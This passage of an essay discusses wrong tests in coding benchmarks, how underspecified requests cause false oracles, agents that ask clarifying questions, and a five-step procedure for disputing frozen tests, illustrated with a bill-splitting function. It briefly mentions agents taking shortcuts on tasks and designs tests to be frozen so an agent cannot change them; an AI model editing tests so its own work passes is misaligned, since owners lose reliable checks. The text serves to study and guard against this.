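With f = 0.019 and n = 40, this is 1 − 0.981⁴⁰, or about 54%. The table shows how quickly the chance grows with the size of the suite:

| Tests in the suite | Expected number of wrong tests | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 17% |
| 40 | 0.76 | 54% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 85% |

To keep the chance of at least one wrong test among 40 below 5%, the error rate would have to be about 0.13%, or one wrong test in roughly 780.

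With these numbers, requiring a program to pass every test, as SWE-bench does, can reject many correct programs. Suppose that 90 of 100 programs are correct, that the tests catch all 10 wrong ones, and that a suite with a false oracle rejects every correct program. The owner would then reject 58 programs, of which 48 are correct. A rejection would be weak evidence that the program was wrong, even though 98% of the individual tests are right.

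The actual damage should be smaller, because a program still passes if it happens to share the tester's guess, such as that the first person pays the odd cent. It is still serious, since Sion and April counted 6 of 15 correct programs blocked by tests written from the specification alone.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a tester who guesses at an open point may write several tests that depend on that guess. Suppose the 40 tests consist of ten groups of four, and each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The expected number of wrong tests is still 0.76, but the chance of having any falls to about 17%. If a group is wrong, though, its four tests fail together, and an owner could easily mistake one wrong guess for four pieces of evidence against the program.

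Accepting programs that pass, say, 95% of the tests would not solve the problem, because a program with real faults may also fail only a few tests, as the agents' version of `less` did. Somebody has to read the failing tests to find out whether the program or the tests are at fault.

### Is this only a problem of benchmarks?

The audits found these defects in tests from merged patches, and tests written from a request would avoid many of them. A tester with only the request would not have demanded a function called `get_annotation` or solutions to two unmentioned problems in SymPy. OpenAI likewise attributes many overly strict tests to developers having written them to validate a specific change.

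There is also a direct comparison. The company Datacurve makes DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks. According to Epoch AI, its tasks are written from scratch, and its hand-written tests check observable behaviour instead of a particular implementation. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit in which Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each solution was correct:

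| Benchmark | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Since the tasks were a random sample, these figures do not have the selection problem of the SWE-bench Verified audit. Datacurve was assessing its own product, and the judge may have made mistakes, but the difference is so large that the origin of the tests probably accounts for at least part of it. However, a low rate for DeepSWE does not show that an independent tester would do as well. People who devise both a task and its tests know what they meant and can add a missing detail to the description, while a separate tester who receives a finished request cannot do either.

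The reply fails for points that the request leaves open, because these cause false oracles even when no patch is involved. Most of the genuine false oracles in Sion and April's experiment required behaviour that the specification left open. The same thing happened in their pilot with 20 short programming tasks. The builder failed only one task, where the hidden tests required a particular treatment of negative numbers that the description did not cover.

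Such errors become common when requests are incomplete. In another part of their study, Haeri and Ghelichi gave testers incomplete descriptions of eight functions from Python's standard library and judged the results against the real functions. Tests written from the descriptions alone rejected correct programs in 23 of 34 checks, while tests based on the library's documented behaviour rejected none. But on 24 well-specified problems from a public benchmark, a list of rules did not help testers detect faults. An owner can therefore rely on the reply more when the request is more complete.

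Many requests to coding agents are probably more like the user reports in SWE-bench than like a careful specification. Those reports started conversations in which developers could ask what the user meant. In a 2024 audit, at least one of three developers found the description underspecified in 38.3% of a random sample of tasks. For an owner, this may be the most relevant number in the audits. Better tests would not have lowered it, because the developers were judging the requests.

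## Settling open points and correcting the tests

When a tester finds an open point, the agent will still choose some behavior there, and the owner will receive it. Careful writing reduces the number of such points but doesn't eliminate them. *TestJack* classifies 29 of the 113 task descriptions in DeepSWE as underspecified, even though people wrote them from scratch and reviewed them.

### Four choices

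The tester can handle an open point in four ways:

| Choice | Example for split_bill | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner | Is a refund an error, or does it give negative shares? | The owner's time, and a delay |
| Accept every reasonable answer | The shares may come in any order | The owner gets whichever answer the agent picks |
| Write a default into the request | A bill for no people causes an error | The owner may have wanted something else |
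| Leave the point untested and say so | What happens with 2.5 people | Nobody has checked the behaviour |

A default has to go into the request, because the agent cannot follow a rule that exists only in the tests. The tester and the agent can then work from the same default instead of guessing. The owner should still see a list of the defaults, since a default can be wrong even when the tester and the agent both follow it.

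A test that accepts every reasonable answer is still stricter than leaving the point untested. For example, the sorted test of split_bill allows the shares in any order but rejects shares of 335, 333 and 332. An untested point can also become harder to change later. UT Austin's teaching slides *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity* point out that other software may come to rely on behaviour that nobody chose, and changing it then breaks that software.

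To choose among the four, it helps to start with a question that *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has agents ask themselves: would a real user be happy with any valid option, or do they probably have a preference they didn't mention? If any option would do, the tests should accept them all. Otherwise, the choice depends on the harm of a wrong guess. Asking is worthwhile if

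p × H > c

where p is the chance that the default is wrong, H is the cost of a wrong default, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the owner's time. If a guess about refunds has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would take an hour to fix, guessing takes up 12 minutes on average, so the tester should ask. For a bill with no people, 40 of the 100 imaginary owners wanted an empty list instead of an error. If correcting that takes three minutes, guessing takes up only 1.2 minutes on average, so a default is good enough. These numbers will usually be rough, but the tester should ask about anything that would be hard to undo, such as deleting data or charging a customer. If the owner can't be reached and no default seems defensible, the tester can leave the point untested and report it.

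### How expected values expose open points

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. The request has an ambiguity that is easy to miss until somebody writes down the expected result for 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, without any number that appears twice. A tester may overlook the second reading too, but the example is short enough to show to the owner, who would probably spot an unwanted result at once.

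Software can help to find inputs worth showing. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri, Fakhoury and others have developed since 2022, has a model write many candidate programs and tests for the same request. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it picks the test to show first. If a programs pass a test and b programs fail it, the test scores

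min(a, b) / max(a, b)

so the best test splits the programs into equal halves. Suppose that six of ten versions of split_bill charge the extra cent to the first person and four to the last. A test that expects 334, 333 and 333 in this order scores 4/6, or about 0.67. A test with 900 cents scores 0, because all ten programs pass it. TiCoder would therefore ask about the 1000 cents, and either answer would eliminate at least four programs.

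This method finds nothing when all the agents make the same guess. UT Austin's slides describe six agents that each built a rate limiter, a component that controls how many requests each client can make. Each client has a balance of tokens that refills over time, and each request uses some of them. The task description didn't mention requests that use zero tokens. All six programs allowed them, although the intended rule was to reject them. Five of the six also gave clients a retry time for requests that were too large ever to succeed.

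The method in *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by deliberately writing programs for different answers. A model lists questions about a request and discards any that are irrelevant or already settled in the request. For each remaining question, it proposes two plausible answers and writes three programs for each answer. CONTRA runs all six programs on the same seven or more inputs. An answer's output for an input counts only if at least two of its three programs produce it, which reduces the influence of bugs. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. For split_bill, it would keep the question of who pays the odd cent but discard the one about whether to use a loop. The check can't show whether the owner cares about the difference.

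### Agents that ask questions

Agents can recover much of what a request leaves out if they are allowed to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real software jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The agent first receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, a model that has the complete requirements. A second model checks the client's replies. The agent then writes the software without further help, and the software must pass hidden acceptance tests.

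Li and colleagues compared three conditions for two of the models:

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% of tasks passed | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between the first and last conditions for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Pass rates without questions were very low, probably partly because many of the requests omitted details that any acceptance test needs, such as how to start the program and what its output should look like. The best of the nine models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks when questions were allowed.

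The simulated client always knew the answer, which a real owner may not. Even so, depending on the model, agents misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially missing requirements that the client had fully explained. An owner who answers a question should therefore see the answer again, written as a test or as a sentence in the request.

Agents also miss many of the questions they should ask. Fang and colleagues used 419 incomplete programming tasks, each with a list of the questions a good agent would ask, and 80 complete ones. The agent could ask up to five questions per task. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself what to ask, 59% of its questions matched the list, but it asked only 15% of the listed questions. With the CONTRA method, it asked 37% of them, though only 50% of its questions matched. A request may therefore be incomplete even when the agent asks nothing about it.

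Encouraging agents to ask more can also lead to unnecessary questions. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) studies agents for engineering design rather than software. Allowing the main agent to ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions on tasks whose descriptions were already complete. Limiting it to questions about points it had marked as assumptions eliminated the unnecessary ones, but the agent then failed to ask about some of those points, and three correct outcomes became wrong.

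*Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that training raised the rate of good questions to 51.9%, more than double that of the untrained models. Some newer benchmarks also reward precise questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), annotators remove or obscure three to five important facts in each task, and a tool that stands in for the human reveals one only if a question directly targets it. This favors questions that come from writing tests, since "Who pays the extra cent when three people split 1000 cents?" is much easier to answer than "Is anything unclear?"

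### Showing tests to the owner

An owner can also confirm the tests. Aporia, an experimental programming assistant, asks yes-or-no questions about a planned feature and keeps the answers in an editable list. It turns each answer into a set of tests before another agent writes the code. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026), 14 programmers added features to a conference-management system, once with Aporia and once with Claude Code, both running on the same model.

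Afterwards, the participants described from memory what their programs did. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described conflicted with the code when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. A statistical model that adjusts for the task and the order puts the reduction at 79%. Most of this reduction may have come from the questions rather than the tests. Participants rated the list of decisions 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness but the tests only 3.3, and ten of the 14 were neutral or negative about the tests.

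The older studies of TiCoder focused on the tests. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, found that it could propose a test matching the user's intent within ten attempts for 87% of the problems in one set and 96% in another. Fakhoury and colleagues then asked 15 programmers to pick the correct program, if there was one, from several that a model had written. Each participant did one task in each condition:

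| What participants did first | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and saw all five programs | 40% |
| Confirmed or rejected two tests with expected outputs | 84% |
| Supplied the expected outputs for two tests | 64% |

Participants in the last two conditions had fewer programs to examine because TiCoder removed those that conflicted with their answers. Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant.

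Participants found it harder to supply an answer than to check one. One task involved finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the test with the list 1, 2, 4, 6 and the answer 0 correctly confirmed it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have confirmed a wrong answer if the test had shown one. So it seems safer to show the owner both candidate answers, although neither study tested this.

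In a larger evaluation, a program that always answered correctly replaced the user. Five rounds of feedback, with corrected outputs where necessary, raised the accuracy of two GPT-4 models by 16 to 22 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 45.97 points across all models, but the average calculated from its detailed results is about 33. Real users make mistakes, so even the lower figure is an upper bound.

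An owner may not have time to confirm a hundred tests. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing approval of every test with asking a few targeted questions. Until someone runs that comparison, it seems reasonable to show the owner only the tests that settle an open point, because the request already justifies the others.

### Requirements that appear only during the work

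The strongest objection to fixing tests early is that nobody knows all the requirements before building begins. *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (Swartout and Balzer, 1982) gives two reasons why specifications change during the work. First, the available technology may not permit what the specification describes. A specification may describe a stack (a last-in, first-out list of data items) with unlimited depth, but if the programmer stores it in a fixed-size array, the specification has to include the maximum depth. Second, a way of building something may suggest a better specification. If a programmer builds a text editor's search command from an existing pattern-matching routine, the command could support wildcards with almost no extra work, so the specification may grow to include them.

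Both could happen to split_bill. If the owner connects it to a payment service that refuses amounts under 50 cents, three people can no longer split a bill of 100 cents. And if the agent finds that the project already has a routine for dividing money by percentages, the owner may decide to allow unequal shares.

The objection is correct about requirements, but that doesn't mean writing them down first is a waste. Feather, who worked in the same research group as Swartout and Balzer, described a specification in *Specification and Transformation* (1984) as a contract between the person who wants the system and the person who builds it. He expected the specification to change, partly because attempts to build the system would suggest modifications. He concluded that specifications must be easy to maintain and that the group's tools should record how they evolve.

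Berry and Wing (1984) noted that some successful projects begin with a specification and others with a prototype, and suggested that both methods work because the final program is the second careful attempt at the problem. Prototypes take little effort to build with coding agents, so an owner who is unsure what to ask for can try a rough version built by one agent, throw it away, and then write the request and tests for a fresh agent. The main risk is that the tests will copy accidental behaviour from the prototype.

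Hoare (1996) argued, from engineering experience rather than measurement, that finding a single error or simplification while turning requirements into a specification would justify all the effort spent there. SWE-Clar provides some evidence on how often answers to open points are available early. In the real conversations between clients and freelancers that it draws on, clients revealed many requirements only after their first request. On average, 69% of these appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, but the timestamps don't show when the freelancers started building. The study also left out design work that is hard to test objectively, where clients are perhaps most likely to change their minds after seeing a result.

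So an owner should expect to change some tests. The owner can still do this when the tests are frozen, because freezing is meant to stop only the agent from changing them. Freezing does make changes slower, and for exploratory work, where most requirements are still unknown, the delay may outweigh the benefit.

### A procedure for changing a test

An agent that believes a frozen test is wrong needs a way to report it that doesn't let it decide the matter. Some models took far fewer shortcuts when they could flag a faulty task. A workable procedure has five steps:

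1. The agent submits a dispute. It identifies the failure, quotes the relevant part of the request and explains why its program satisfies it. Meanwhile, the test stays in force.
2. Somebody else decides, preferably not the author of the test. This person reads the request and the test before the agent's argument, and chooses one of three verdicts: the request supports the test, the request contradicts the test, or the request does not settle the question.
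3. If the question is open, the owner settles it. The owner changes the request and the tester changes the tests in the same step, so that the two never disagree. If the test simply contradicted a clear request, the tester corrects it and records the sentence that justifies the correction.
4. The owner's system keeps the old request and tests, along with the dispute and the reason for the decision.
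5. The tester repeats the checks with the reference implementation and the seeded faults, and the owner freezes the new version. The agent receives the amended request, and the system runs the whole suite again.

The whole suite has to run because a new rule can affect tests that nobody changed. Somebody can use the old versions of the tests to review the changes later. If nearly all the changes made a failing program pass, the decider may have been too generous.

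The agent can also help find the consequences of a ruling. In UT Austin's example, a person decides that the rate limiter should tell clients never to retry a request that is too large. The agent implements the rule, then reports that another part of the project still assumes every request can eventually succeed. The agent's job is only to point out the conflict, and a person has to choose whether to change that part or the rule.

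### When the decider is a model or in a hurry

If there are many disputes, an owner will want a model to decide them. This is reasonable for the first two verdicts, which the text of the request settles, as long as the model has to quote that text. CONTRA has a similar rule for discarding questions that the request already answers, where the model has to cite text that supports one answer and rules out the other. When Fang and colleagues removed this whole check, the share of GPT-5-mini's questions that matched the list fell from 36% to 26%, but the result doesn't show how much the citation rule contributed.

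A model should not settle open points on the owner's behalf. The six rate limiters came from four different models, and it would have been easy to mistake their agreement about zero-cost requests for evidence that they were right. *TestJack* describes a related problem in two DeepSWE tasks. Every attempt it audited had passed the official tests, but an automatically written test rejected them all. The task descriptions had two coherent readings, and the new tests required the one that the reference solution happened to use. If the model can't reach a person, it should relax the test to accept both readings or remove it and report the gap.

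A person in a hurry can make the procedure just as useless. An owner who approves every dispute without reading it has in effect let the agent judge its own work. One participant in the Aporia study approved a plan written by Claude Code and realized only while describing the finished program that "I was not careful enough to approve the plan". Mistaken answers matter too, because one wrong answer about a test in TiCoder removes every correct program from the list. Similarly, if the owner ruled wrongly on a frozen test, every program that does what the owner wants would fail it.

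Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip tests they are unsure about. Early users of Aporia felt overwhelmed by too many questions, so the system shows five at a time and asks for a yes or no with an optional comment. For each dispute, the owner could see one input, the two possible outputs and the option "I don't know". To check whether anyone is reading the disputes, the owner's team could occasionally include one that is plainly wrong.

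### Who pays the odd cent

Suppose that the test requiring 334, 333 and 333 in exactly this order got past the reviewer and into the frozen suite for split_bill. The agent's program charges the last person the extra cent, so it fails. The agent disputes the failure:

> The request says "as evenly as possible" and gives no order. The shares 333, 333 and 334 satisfy it.

The decider agrees that the request doesn't specify the order and asks the owner whether the first or last person should pay the extra cent, or whether it doesn't matter. The owner decides that the first person pays.

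The tester then tries to write the expected result for 1001 cents and finds another open point. Two cents are left over, and the ruling doesn't settle whether the second or the third person joins the first in paying an extra cent. The tester asks again, and the owner answers that the extra cents go to people in order. The owner has also decided that refunds are an error and accepted the default for a bill with no people. The amended request reads:

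> Write split_bill(total_cents, people), which divides a bill as evenly as possible and returns each share in whole cents. Any leftover cents go to the first people in order, one cent each. Raise an error if there are no people or the total is negative.

The exact-order test is now valid without any change to its code, and the tester adds one for 1001 cents:

```python
assert list(split_bill(1000, 3)) == [334, 333, 333]
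assert list(split_bill(1001, 3)) == [334, 334, 333]
```

The property test needs one more line to check that no share is larger than the one before it:

```python
assert shares == sorted(shares, reverse=True)
```

The four original claims already determined everything except the order, so every bill now has exactly one right answer. The tester also adds tests for the two errors. The case of 2.5 people stays on the list of untested points.

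The program was admissible when the agent delivered it, so the owner's records should show a change to the request, not a mistake by the agent. The program is wrong under the new request, so the agent has to change it before the whole suite runs again.
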